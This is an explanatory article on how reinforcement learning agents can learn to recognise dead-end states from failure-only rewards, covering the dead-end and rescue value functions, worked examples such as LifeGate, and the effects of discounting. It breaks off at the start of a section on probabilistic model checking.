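# Learning to recognise dead-ends from failure rewards: the value function, the security condition and their limits

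## What is a dead-end, and why is it hard to notice?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each decision changes the situation the next one has to deal with. A program, called an agent, acts, observes what happens, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Game-playing programs and robot controllers learn this way, and researchers have tried the same mathematics on records of hospital treatment. In many of these problems, some mistakes make failure certain, whatever the agent does afterwards, but the agent continues to act for a while before it fails. A dead-end is a situation the agent is in during that interval.

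Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that an agent learn a second value function for dead-ends, separate from the one for its task, and use it to limit its exploration. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to intensive care in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*. Both papers rely on about a dozen standard terms.

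### The standard terms

One traveller trying to catch a flight can illustrate all of them.

A *state*, s, is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For the traveller, it is where she is and what time it is. An *action*, a, is one of the choices she has in that state, such as calling a taxi or taking the train. The *transition probability* T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. If the train from her home reaches the interchange on time on eight mornings in ten, that transition has probability 0.8.

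States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The traveller's state therefore has to include the time. If it were only "at the interchange", it would not distinguish mornings when she has an hour to spare from mornings when she can no longer catch the plane.

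A *policy*, π, is a rule for choosing actions. In general it is probabilistic, and π(s, a) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. Someone who takes the train on nine mornings in ten and a taxi on the tenth has a policy with π(home, train) = 0.9. The safety guarantees in this field are limits on these probabilities. An *episode* is one complete run of the problem, here one trip to the airport. It ends at a *terminal state*, which for the traveller is a seat on the plane or a closed gate, and no reward arrives after that.

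The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some moment to the end of the episode. If catching the flight is worth 100 and the taxi costs 40, a successful taxi ride has a return of 60. A *discount factor*, γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later, so that the return becomes

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the reward of 100 for catching the flight counts as only 81 if it comes on the third step, whereas with γ = 1 it counts as 100 whenever it comes.

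The *action-value function* Q^π(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and following policy π from then on. A taxi that arrives in time on nine mornings in ten has a value of 0.9 × 100 − 40 = 50. If the agent follows the best possible policy after the first action, instead of π, the result is the optimal action-value function, Q∗(s, a). It satisfies the *Bellman optimality equation*, which ties the value of an action to the values one step later:

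Q∗(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q∗(s′, a′) )

r is the reward for the step, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. A terminal state adds nothing beyond the reward for reaching it. In the train example, γ = 1 and the ticket costs 10. The traveller reaches the interchange on time with probability 0.8, in which case her best option is worth 90. She is late with probability 0.2, in which case her best remaining option is worth 20. The train is therefore worth −10 + 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 66, which is more than the taxi. She doesn't need to list every way the morning could go, because the values at the interchange account for everything after it.

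*Q-learning* finds these values from experience, without knowing the transition probabilities. The agent keeps a table with one estimate for each state and action, and after every step it moves the relevant entry part of the way towards what it has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Suppose the train's entry in the traveller's table is 50. This morning she pays 10 and arrives on time at an interchange worth 90, so the new estimate is 80. With a step size α of 0.1, the entry rises from 50 to 53. If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the table converges to Q∗.

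The Q-learning update uses the best next action whether or not the agent took it, so Q-learning can learn from clumsy behaviour or from records of what somebody else did. Each update carries information back only one step. If a traveller misses a plane, the value of the last leg of the journey falls first, and the value of leaving home late changes only after many more trips.

### Failure states and dead-ends

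A *failure state* is a terminal state that counts as failure, and the agent receives a signal when it gets there. (The papers write "undesired" or "negative" terminal state.) In a video game it might be the loss of a life, and in hospital records it is the patient's death. A *dead-end* is a non-terminal state from which every course of action ends in a failure state with probability one. In symbols, s is a dead-end if, for every policy π,

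P^π( the episode ends in a failure state, starting from s ) = 1.

A state is a dead-end only if every course of action from it leads to failure. A traveller on a slow train is in a dead-end if she is too far out for any other transport to make up the time. She will miss her flight whether she stays on, gets off or runs for a taxi. A traveller with a bad plan but an hour to spare is not in a dead-end, because a better plan would still get her onto the plane.

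*Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, 2020), a patent application from Microsoft, adds two conditions that the 2021 definition does not have. It rules out any positive reward on the way into the dead-end or anywhere after it, and it requires an upper bound on the number of steps before failure. The looser 2021 definition is more useful, because failure can be certain even when there is no limit on how many steps it takes.

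An agent that has entered a dead-end never gets out. To see why, let s be a dead-end, and let a be an action that can lead from s to some non-terminal state s′, so that T(s, a, s′) > 0. Suppose s′ were not a dead-end. Then some plan starting at s′ would avoid failure with probability ε > 0. The agent could take a in s and, if it landed in s′, follow that plan. It would then avoid failure with probability at least T(s, a, s′) · ε > 0, which contradicts s being a dead-end. So s′ must also be a dead-end. The same reasoning rules out success as the next step, so any terminal state directly after a dead-end is a failure state. The argument applies again at each later step, so the agent passes only through dead-ends until it fails. Fatemi and colleagues also prove the converse, that if every action in s leads with certainty to a dead-end or straight to failure, then s is itself a dead-end.

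Dead-ends therefore form regions that can be entered but not left, so the last choice that could have changed the outcome always comes before entering one. Microsoft's *Using reinforcement learning to identify high-risk states and treatments in healthcare*, a plain-language account of the 2021 work, places the critical point for a patient one step before the dead-end, where there is still a chance to save them.

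The 2021 paper calls a state a rescue state if success is reachable from it with probability one. Rescue states are the opposite extreme from dead-ends, and most states are neither. In a rescue state the agent still has to choose a right action at every step, because a wrong one can lead to a state where success is no longer assured, whereas in a dead-end no action can prevent failure.

### Why the entrance is hard to see

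An agent gets a signal when it fails, but usually not when it enters a dead-end. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri use the example of a game in which the player has to cross a bridge. If the agent steps off the edge, it loses a life only after a fall of random length. During the fall it still chooses actions and moves from state to state, much as it did on the bridge.

Real dead-ends can be hard to notice. *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) describes an ageing part in an expensive factory machine. The operators delay replacing it because stopping production costs money. Efficiency falls, the part fails at some unknown time, and the readings beforehand may not show how close that time is. In medicine, according to Microsoft, a patient can enter a dead-end well before clinicians can observe it.

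Fatemi and colleagues built a small grid world called LifeGate to study the problem in a setting where the right answer is known. The agent occupies one cell and has five actions: up, down, left, right, and do nothing. Walls block its way but do no harm. The agent's goal is to reach one of the cells called life gates, which end the episode in success. Other cells, called death gates, end it in failure.

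Each remaining cell is in either the ordinary area or the dead-end area. In the ordinary area, a drift pushes the agent one cell to the right with probability 40%, whatever it has chosen; otherwise it makes its chosen move. In the dead-end area, its choice has no effect. At each step it moves right with probability 70% and stays where it is with probability 30%, until it reaches a death gate. The published map shows the two areas in different colours, but the agent's state contains only its horizontal and vertical position.

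An ordinary cell is dangerous, though not itself a dead-end, when a dead-end cell lies immediately to its right. If the agent chooses "right" there, it is certain to enter the dead-end area, by its own move or by the drift. If it chooses anything else, the drift still carries it in with probability 40%, so some agents enter without having made a mistake. Choosing "right" makes entry two and a half times as likely.

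Now suppose the agent has crossed it, chooses "left" and slides right. This is weak evidence that the agent is in the dead-end area, since the same thing happens seven times in ten there and four times in ten in the ordinary area. If the agent chooses "left" and does not move, that would be stronger evidence to someone who knew the rules. But this agent starts without knowing them, and an agent also stays put when it walks into a wall.

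The length of the fall makes it hard to trace the failure to its cause. From a dead-end cell five moves short of a death gate, the fall takes 5 / 0.7, or about 7.1, steps on average. Only about one fall in six takes exactly five steps, and about one in ten takes ten or more. A fall has no maximum length, so a definition with a fixed bound would not fit LifeGate. The actions closest to the failure did not cause it, because all five available actions have the same effect inside the dead-end area. The step that mattered came earlier, and how much earlier varies between episodes, so blaming the action a fixed number of steps before the failure will often pick the wrong one.

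The task is still learnable, because the agent observes which cell it is in, and a cell that is a dead-end in one episode is a dead-end in all of them. The agent can therefore use the endings of many episodes to identify dead-ends that it couldn't identify from a single step.

### What the task reward hides

An agent already learns a value function for its task, and failure normally lowers the values it learns, but this is not enough for it to recognise dead-ends.

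The task value sometimes reveals the probability of failure. Suppose LifeGate gives a reward of +1 at a life gate and −1 at a death gate, with no discount and no other rewards, and a policy always reaches one gate or the other. If its probability of failure from some cell is p, the value of that cell is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, so we can recover p from the value. This works only because there are two possible outcomes and no other rewards. In chess, if a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, a position worth 0 may be a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing. Rewards along the way can also hide the probability of failure. An action that brings a gain of 10 with probability 0.9 and a failure worth −10 with probability 0.1 has a value of 8, and so does an action that brings a gain of 8 every time. The two actions are equally good for the task, but their value doesn't show that the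 first has a one-in-ten chance of failure.

A heavier penalty for failure does not reliably repair this. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) examines the matter for planning problems, in which the program looks for the cheapest way to a goal. Suppose the agent pays a finite penalty D on meeting a dead-end, and the process stops there. Take a state with a single action, which leads to a dead-end with probability 1 − ε and to the goal with probability ε. If the action itself costs ε(D + 1), the expected cost of the state is

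ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε.

With D = 100 and ε = 0.1, that comes to 100.1. The state still offers a one-in-ten chance of reaching the goal, yet it looks worse than a dead-end, which offers no chance and has a cost of 100. Raising D doesn't fix this, because for any penalty, an action with a high enough cost produces the same reversal. The ordering is defensible as a ranking by cost, but it is wrong as a guide to which states are dead-ends.

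Fatemi and his co-authors instead leave the task reward alone and learn a separate value function from a reward that reflects only failure, which is minus one on entering a failure state and zero on every other step. It remains to show that this function can be used to identify a dead-end before the failure occurs, and to establish what guarantees hold for an agent that acts on its values, both when they are exact and when they are estimates.

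## How does a reward of minus one at failure turn a value into a probability?

The separate value function belongs to a second decision problem. Fatemi and colleagues keep the states, actions and transition probabilities of the original problem, but make the −1 at failure the only reward and use no discount (γ = 1). The agent doesn't have to act separately in this auxiliary problem, because every step it takes in the original problem is also a step in the auxiliary one, with a different reward.

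An episode of the auxiliary problem has only two possible returns. A failure state is terminal, so an episode enters one at most once. If the episode fails, its rewards add up to −1, and if it doesn't, they add up to 0. In LifeGate, an agent that slides for five steps before it reaches a death gate gets the same −1 as an agent that slides for fifteen. (With a discount, the longer slide would count for less.)

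Let p be the probability that the episode fails if the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π afterwards. The average return is then

Q_D^π(s, a) = p · (−1) + (1 − p) · 0 = −p.

This is the policy's own failure value. If 230 out of 1,000 such episodes fail, the average return is −0.23. Task rewards don't affect this number. In the earlier example, two actions are both worth 8 for the task, but one has a one-in-ten chance of failure. If no failure can come later, that action has a failure value of −0.1 and the other has a failure value of 0.

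The dead-end value function, Q_D∗, is the optimal version, in which the agent avoids failure as well as anyone could after the first action:

Q_D∗(s, a) = max Q_D^π(s, a) = −min P^π( failure, after a in s ),

where the maximum and the minimum run over all policies π. The largest of several negative numbers is the one nearest to zero, so maximising this reward is the same as minimising the probability of failure. Some policy does attain the minimum. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) restates the standard result that an undiscounted problem with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy, as long as its values are finite, and here they lie between −1 and 0.

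### Learning the values from experience

Q-learning finds Q_D∗ in the same way as it finds a task value. In the version that Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri give, the agent starts with 0 for every state and action, and after each step from s to s′ it makes the update

Q_D(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q_D(s, a) + α · ( r_D + v′ ).

If s′ is a failure state, r_D = −1 and v′ = 0. If s′ is an ordinary state, r_D = 0 and v′ = max Q_D(s′, a′), the value of the safest next action according to the current estimates. If s′ is a successful terminal state, both are 0.

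Suppose that state x always leads to state y, y always leads to failure, and each state has only one action. Both values start at 0, and α = 0.5. In the first episode, x stays at 0 because y is still at 0 when the agent updates x. The value of y then falls to −0.5. After the second episode, x is at −0.25 and y is at −0.75. After the third, x is at −0.5 and y is at −0.875. Both values approach −1, although the agent never receives a penalty for its action in x.

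Negative values spread back more slowly when each state has several actions. A dead-end cell in LifeGate has five actions, all with an exact value of −1. But if the agent has tried only four of them, the fifth still has its starting value of 0, so the maximum is 0 and the update passes no negative value back to the preceding cell. The update can pass one back only after the agent has seen all five actions go wrong.

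A dead-end gets its low value from the values of the states after it, and with γ = 1 its value tends to −1 however long the fall is. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri write, confusingly, that the reward for entering a dead-end ends up between −1 and 0 during training, depending on the length of the fall, but their update has no such reward.

### Dead-ends are the states where every action is worth −1

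A state s is a dead-end if and only if Q_D∗(s, a) = −1 for every action a. Both directions follow from what the values mean.

If s is a dead-end, every policy fails from s with probability one, whatever its first action. The return is therefore −1 with probability one, so its expected value is also −1. Hence Q_D∗(s, a) = −1 for every action a.

Suppose that Q_D∗(s, a) = −1 for every action a. Then the smallest achievable probability of failure is 1, whichever action the agent takes first. Every policy therefore fails from s with probability 1, so s is a dead-end by definition.

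To test whether a state is a dead-end, we only need to look at its best action. V_D∗(s) is the maximum of Q_D∗(s, a) over the actions. No value can be lower than −1, so if the maximum is −1, every action has a value of −1.

When a single action is worth −1, taking it removes any way out, but the state's other actions may still offer one. In an ordinary LifeGate cell just left of the dead-end area, the action "right" is worth −1. The other four are worth −0.4 because of the drift, or lower if there are further dangers ahead. The cell is a dead-end only if all five actions are worth −1.

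### The three parts of the probability

For actions with values between −1 and 0, we can take the probability apart. With γ = 1, the Bellman optimality equation for the auxiliary problem is

Q_D∗(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · ( r_D(s, a, s′) + V_D∗(s′) ),

with V_D∗ = 0 at every terminal state. The next state s′ must be of one of four kinds:

| Next state | Reward on this step | Value from there on | Total contribution |
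|---|---|---|---|
| Failure state | −1 | 0 | −F_D(s, a) |
| Dead-end | 0 | −1 | −P_D(s, a) |
| Successful terminal state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any other state | 0 | above −1, at most 0 | −M_D(s, a) |

F_D is the probability that the action leads straight to failure, and P_D the probability that it leads to a dead-end. The dead-end row uses the result just proved, that a dead-end has a value of exactly −1. M_D collects what is left:

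M_D(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) · ( −V_D∗(s′) ), summed over the other states s′.

Each term is the probability of reaching s′ times the smallest probability of failing from there. M_D is therefore the probability that the next state is neither a dead-end nor a failure, and that the agent fails later all the same, despite the safest play. It is not the probability of landing in one of those other states, which can be much larger. Adding up the rows and changing the sign gives the decomposition that Fatemi and colleagues prove:

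−Q_D∗ = P_D + F_D + M_D,

with all four terms taken at the same state and action.

P_D + F_D is the probability that the next step puts success out of reach. M_D covers cases where success is still possible after that step but chance later leads to failure.

The decomposition also shows that an action has the value −1 if and only if P_D + F_D = 1. In every state of the last kind, the agent can still avoid failure with some probability, so such a state contributes less to M_D than the probability of reaching it. The three parts can therefore add up to 1 only if the action never leads to such a state or to success.

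### A worked example

Suppose an agent in state s has three actions. Action A leads to a dead-end with probability 0.6, to failure with probability 0.1 and to success with probability 0.3. Action B always leads to a state s1, where the safest action fails with probability 0.2. Action C leads to a dead-end with probability 0.3, to s1 with probability 0.5 and to success with probability 0.2.

| Action | P_D | F_D | M_D | Q_D∗ |
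|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.7 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | −0.4 |

B is the best of the three, so V_D∗(s) = −0.2, and an agent in s that always acts as safely as possible fails one time in five.

A value by itself doesn't show how the probability splits between P_D and F_D. A fourth action with a 40% chance of a dead-end and a 60% chance of success would also be worth −0.4, the same as C. With C, though, a quarter of the risk comes through s1, after the agent has made another choice. To get P_D and F_D separately, an agent would have to know which states are dead-ends and how likely each transition is. Q-learning doesn't need this information, but it learns only the sum of P_D and F_D.

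### The smallest possible risk and the actual risk

−Q_D∗ is the probability of failure if the agent takes action a and then acts as safely as possible. It is therefore a lower bound on the risk of taking a and then following any policy π, and most policies are riskier. The risk under π is −Q_D^π.

The difference can reverse the order of the actions. Suppose s1 also has an action that fails with probability 0.9, and a policy always takes it. Under this policy, B fails with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. A still fails with probability 0.7, because the agent makes no later choice that could affect the outcome. B had the lowest risk of the three and now has the highest, so an agent that used Q_D∗ to choose B and then followed this policy in s1 would have picked the worst action.

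*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) computes both kinds of risk in a grid world of 36 cells. The 11 cells along the left and bottom edges are error states, which end the episode in failure. One goal lies right beside them and another in the far corner, and each move goes astray with probability 0.21. Under the policy with the smallest risk, all 25 other cells have a failure probability below 0.13. The policy that reaches a goal soonest, and so earns the most discounted reward, exceeds 0.13 in two cells because it moves along the error states there towards the nearby goal instead of turning away. In those two cells, −Q_D∗ would still be below 0.13. The faster policy's average value is 0.46, against 0.442 for the safest policy.

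So the exact values are more informative near −1 than near 0. A value of −0.7 for a treatment means that at least seven in ten such patients would die even if every later decision were the best one available. A value of −0.05 means only that some course of treatment would keep the risk of death down to one in twenty, and a patient whose doctors don't know that course may be in much greater danger. Fatemi and colleagues describe 1 + Q_D∗ as the "maximum hope of a positive outcome", because it is the chance of survival when every later decision is the best one available.

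The same distinction separates Q_D∗ from an ordinary prediction of outcomes. A model trained on past states, each labelled with how its episode ended, estimates how often episodes failed under the policy that produced the data, which is what that policy's Q_D^π measures. If 60% of patients in some condition died because most of them got the wrong drug, the model will predict 0.6, even if the right drug would have brought deaths down to 20%. The maximum in the Q-learning update replaces the actual later decisions with the safest ones. For a related reason, Fatemi and colleagues say they don't expect supervised learning from immediate outcomes to give equivalent results.

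Sometimes we want a policy's own risk, for example when engineers need to know how often a finished controller will fail. To learn that risk, the agent replaces the maximum in the update with an average over the policy's own choices, Σ π(s′, a′) · Q_D(s′, a′). *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains a "safety critic" of this kind, though with a discount. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) learns the corresponding probability of success for a fixed robot controller, without a discount.

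### The rescue value function

Fatemi and colleagues define a second auxiliary problem with the same states, actions and transitions as the first. Again γ = 1, but the reward is +1 on entering a successful terminal state and 0 otherwise. Its value function, Q_R, is called the rescue value function. By the same argument as before, Q_R^π(s, a) is the probability that policy π succeeds after action a in state s, and Q_R∗(s, a) is the highest such probability that any policy can achieve. A state is a rescue state exactly when its best action has a Q_R∗ of 1.

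If every policy is sure to end the episode, and every ending is either a failure or a success, the second function repeats the first. Under any policy π, the probabilities of success and failure then add up to 1, so

Q_R^π(s, a) = 1 + Q_D^π(s, a).

Adding 1 doesn't change which policy is best. Taking the maximum over all policies on both sides therefore gives

Q_R∗(s, a) = 1 + Q_D∗(s, a).

In the worked example, the rescue values are 0.3 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C. Calculating them directly gives the same numbers. For C, the chance of immediate success is 0.2, and the route through s1 adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

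The equation can fail when a third outcome is possible, such as a draw in chess or an endless loop, which avoids defeat without being a win. Q_R∗ can then be smaller than 1 + Q_D∗, but never larger. Fatemi and colleagues assume only that every state has a path to a terminal state with nonzero probability. This doesn't guarantee that every policy ends the episode, so Q_R∗ and 1 + Q_D∗ can differ in their general setting.

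Where the equation does hold, Q_R∗ adds nothing in theory, and Fatemi and colleagues agree that checking it is redundant if the exact Q_D∗ and a suitable threshold are available. In practice neither is, so they train a network for Q_R to confirm the first network's estimates. If the learned Q_R and 1 + Q_D differ widely in a problem where they should be equal, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, since both networks learn from the same episodes and can have the same gaps.

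Successful endings matter for Q_D even though they bring no reward there. Fontanari and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated legged robot that had to travel forward without falling. They trained a network on falls alone, with no fixed value for reaching the target. The network classified every state as unsafe, including the 23.6% of test states that were safe by the test's standard of a 99% chance of success. Another 74.6% were unsafe, and the rest were too close to the threshold to label. Fontanari and colleagues attribute the result to falls providing the only fixed value for the estimates to move towards.

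In the auxiliary problem for Q_D, the other fixed value is 0, for a successful terminal state. A table keeps that value automatically, because its entries start at 0 and the agent never takes an action in a terminal state. In a neural network, an update for one state also shifts the estimates for similar states, so the training program has to set v′ to 0 explicitly whenever an episode ends in success.

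### Earlier work on the same idea

The idea that a reward at failure can measure a probability is older than the work on dead-ends. Geibel's *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (2001) defined risk as the probability of entering a fatal state and used an undiscounted criterion for it. Geibel and Wysotzki then proved that risk equals expected return. They use a cost of 1 where Fatemi and colleagues use a reward of −1, and the agent incurs it when moving from the error state to an extra, empty state. The total is still 1 or 0, so its average is the probability of an error. An error state itself has a risk of 1 because the cost is still to come, whereas under Fatemi and colleagues' convention a failure state has a value of 0 because the penalty has already arrived.

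Geibel and Wysotzki also point out that a variant of Q-learning finds the policy with the smallest risk. The negative of this minimum risk is the same function as Q_D∗ at every non-terminal state. Their goal, however, is the policy with the highest task value among those whose risk stays below a limit. Their algorithm searches for it by starting with risk alone and giving the task value more and more weight until the risk in some state exceeds the limit.

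Researchers in probabilistic planning, where the program usually knows the transition probabilities in advance, arrived at the companion function, Q_R. Their MAXPROB problem is to find the policy with the highest probability of reaching the goal. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, formulate it with an undiscounted reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the same rewards that define Q_R. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) assigns a cost of −1 to reaching the goal, which is equivalent to a reward of 1.

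*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* defines a dead-end as a state from which the highest probability of reaching the goal is 0, which corresponds to Q_R∗ = 0 for every action. When every episode must end in the goal or in failure, this matches Fatemi and colleagues' definition, which uses Q_D∗ = −1. A state from which the agent can only loop forever is a dead-end under the first definition, because the agent cannot reach the goal, but not under the second, because the agent never fails.

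Geibel and Wysotzki used the number to limit the risk of a whole policy, measured from a given state. In 2019, Fatemi and colleagues used it instead to limit how often a policy may choose each individual action.

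## Why is there no discount, and what does leaving it out cost?

Reinforcement learning programs commonly use a discount factor a little below 1, such as 0.99. Fatemi and his co-authors use γ = 1 for both auxiliary problems because with a discount the dead-end value is no longer a probability.

Suppose an agent is certain to fail on the K-th step from now. The penalty of −1 is delayed by K − 1 steps, each of which multiplies it by γ, so the return is −γ^(K−1). The table gives this return for three values of K.

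| Discount factor | Failure in 10 steps | In 100 steps | In 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.91 | −0.37 | −0.00004 |
| 0.999 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.37 |
| 0.9999 | −0.999 | −0.99 | −0.90 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a dead-end 100 steps from failure would have a value of −0.37, the same as an action that fails immediately with probability 0.37 and otherwise succeeds. Fatemi and colleagues cap the probability that a policy chooses an action at 1 + Q_D, so the cap for the dead-end would be 0.63 when it should be 0.

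When both the outcome and the delay are random, the discounted value is −p times the average of γ^(K−1) over the episodes that fail. This combines the likelihood of failure with the delay, so the value alone does not determine p. In LifeGate, a dead-end cell five moves short of a death gate has a value of −0.94 with γ = 0.99 and −0.53 with γ = 0.9.

Discounting can only make danger look smaller, because γ^(K−1) is never more than 1 and so can only move a policy's failure value, including the best policy's, towards 0. The error grows with the delay before failure, so it is largest for the slow failures that are hardest to notice by other means.

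A discount can also change which action looks safest. Suppose one action fails at once with probability 0.5 and otherwise succeeds, while another leads to certain failure on the 100th step. With γ = 0.99, their values are −0.5 and −0.37, so the agent picks certain failure over an even chance of success. It would make the same choice if the certain failure came on the 70th step or later.

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) treats γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. The discounted dead-end value is then minus the smallest probability of failing before a random timer stops the episode harmlessly. With γ = 0.99, this timer, which doesn't exist in a real fall, runs for 100 steps on average and has a 37% chance of outlasting the 99 steps of delay in the example.

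### What the discount guarantees

In many problems, a discount keeps the sum of rewards finite. Q_D doesn't need one for that, because its returns are always −1 or 0. But a discount also guarantees that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution.

The right-hand side of the Bellman equation defines the Bellman operator, which takes any table of values and computes a new one. The operator returns the exact values unchanged, so they are a fixed point. With γ below 1, the operator is a contraction, which means that applying it to two tables shrinks the largest difference between them to at most γ times what it was. There can't be two fixed points, since the difference between them would have to both shrink and stay the same. Applying the operator repeatedly, which is called value iteration, therefore converges to the one fixed point from any starting table. With γ = 1, the largest difference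 may not shrink at all.

A problem with one ordinary state is enough to show what goes wrong. The agent has two actions. "Wait" returns it to the same state. "Leap" fails with probability 0.5 and otherwise succeeds. Waiting is worth V, the value of the state itself, and leaping is worth −0.5, so the Bellman equation is

V = max(V, −0.5).

Every number from −0.5 to 0 solves this equation. If value iteration starts at 0, it stays at 0. If it starts at −1, the first sweep gives −0.5, and it stays there.

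Q-learning works from sampled outcomes, so it may not settle at either end. The update for "wait" moves its entry towards the larger of the two entries, so the entry for "wait" can rise but never fall. Suppose both entries start at −1 and a few lucky leaps raise the entry for "leap" to −0.25. Updates then raise "wait" as well. Later failures bring "leap" back towards −0.5, but once "wait" is the larger entry, its updates leave it unchanged.

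If waiting forever counts as survival, the right answer is 0, because the agent can avoid failure with certainty by never leaping. This makes sense for a robot that can park safely, but a patient can't remain unchanged in intensive care forever. For a patient, the endless wait is a flaw in the model, and −0.5 is the more useful number.

The example meets Fatemi and colleagues' requirement that every state have some path to a terminal state, because leaping always ends the episode. But their proof of the decomposition also assumes that every episode under the safest policy ends in death or recovery, and here the safest policy is to wait forever. The decomposition still holds, because an endless episode has a return of 0, just like a successful one. However, their reading of 1 + Q_D∗ as the maximum hope of a positive outcome is wrong here, since 1 + Q_D∗ is 1 but the agent's best chance of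 success is 0.5, which is the value of Q_R∗.

The equation for the rescue value is V = max(V, 0.5), and every number from 0.5 to 1 solves it. Adding 1 to the solutions for Q_D gives this same range, but the correct solution is now the smallest instead of the largest. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) explains that, in general, the highest probability of reaching a goal is the smallest solution of its equation, and that value iteration finds it by starting at 0. The smallest probability of failure is also the smallest solution of its equation. A table that starts at 0 therefore suits both functions, and Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri start theirs at 0.

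A neural network doesn't have this protection, because its estimates usually don't start at exactly 0 and nothing corrects the estimate for the loop once it has drifted.

### When is the solution unique?

Planning researchers have two standard conditions for leaving out the discount in stochastic shortest path problems, in which an agent tries to reach a terminal state at the lowest total cost. *Bayesian learning for the stochastic shortest path problem* (2026) restates these conditions, which go back to Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. The first is that some policy must be proper, meaning it reaches the terminal state with probability one from every state. The second is that every improper policy must have a value of minus infinity in some state, so that putting off the end forever is heavily penalised.

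In the example, the first condition holds because "always leap" is proper, but the second fails because waiting has zero cost. In the auxiliary problem for Q_D, every step that doesn't end in failure has zero cost, so any loop that the agent can stay in violates the second condition. *Convex duality for stochastic shortest path problems in known and unknown environments* (2022) avoids such loops by assuming a minimum cost for every step. With that assumption, Q_D would no longer measure only the risk of failure. If each step cost 0.001, an episode that succeeds after 100 steps would score −0.1, as though it carried a 10% risk of failure.

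The ambiguity doesn't affect dead-ends. Failure is certain from a dead-end, so the agent can't loop forever there and every policy is proper. Every solution of the Bellman equation therefore gives a dead-end the value −1.

But a solution may also give −1 to states that are not dead-ends. If "leap" always failed, the equation would be V = max(V, −1), and a table that started at −1 would stay there. It would mark the state as a dead-end even though the agent could avoid failure by waiting. This is one way that pessimistic starting values cause false alarms.

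### Time limits

One remedy is to end every episode after a fixed number of steps and include the number of steps left in the state. If the agent waits with ten steps left, it moves to a state with nine left, so it never returns to the same state. The program sets the values for zero steps left and works backwards. Each sweep uses only values the previous sweep has settled, so there is one solution even without a discount.

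The designer has to decide whether a timeout counts as survival, which gives a value of 0 in the example, or as failure, which gives −0.5. A time limit also hides failures that would happen after it. If a timeout counts as survival, a dead-end 100 steps from failure has a value of 0 when only 50 steps remain. Within the limit, though, a late failure counts as much as an early one. The table also has to be larger, because it needs a separate set of values for each number of steps left.

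Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, use this backward order for control problems with up to 40 dimensions. They divide the time available into slices and train one set of network weights per slice, starting with the last and freezing each set before moving on. Time and motion are continuous in their problems, so they approximate both in small steps. Their equation for a slice averages values from the later, frozen slice with values from the slice in training. Only the values in training can still change, and their weight is below 1, which makes the operator a contraction without a discount. They prove that the exact solution of this scheme approaches the undiscounted one as the steps shrink. However, their values measure how close a system comes to failure, not the probability that it fails.

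### A discount factor close to 1

Another option is to use a very weak discount. With γ = 0.9999, a dead-end 100 steps from failure has a value of −0.99, which is close enough to −1 for most purposes.

But learning becomes slower. With γ = 0.99, the contraction guarantees that value iteration reduces its largest error a hundredfold within 459 sweeps. With γ = 0.9999, the same guaranteed reduction takes about 46,000 sweeps. These are worst-case figures, and many problems converge faster.

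Approximation weakens the guarantee further. Lee and colleagues quote a standard bound for a policy that always picks the action with the highest current value. If each update has an error of at most δ, the policy's value falls short of the best possible by at most 2βδ / (1 − β)², where β is the contraction factor. With β = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, the bound is about 20. This is uninformative because dead-end values all lie between −1 and 0, so the shortfall can never exceed 1. A neural network may still learn good values, but the contraction does not guarantee it.

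Another option is to keep an ordinary discount and change the threshold at which a value counts as dangerous. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) do this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* for problems without randomness in which every dead-end leads to failure within a known number of steps.

### Removing loops and computing two bounds

Probabilistic model checking is the branch of computer science that verifies systems by computing the probabilities of events such as failure. Its programs usually take every transition probability as input, and they keep γ = 1.

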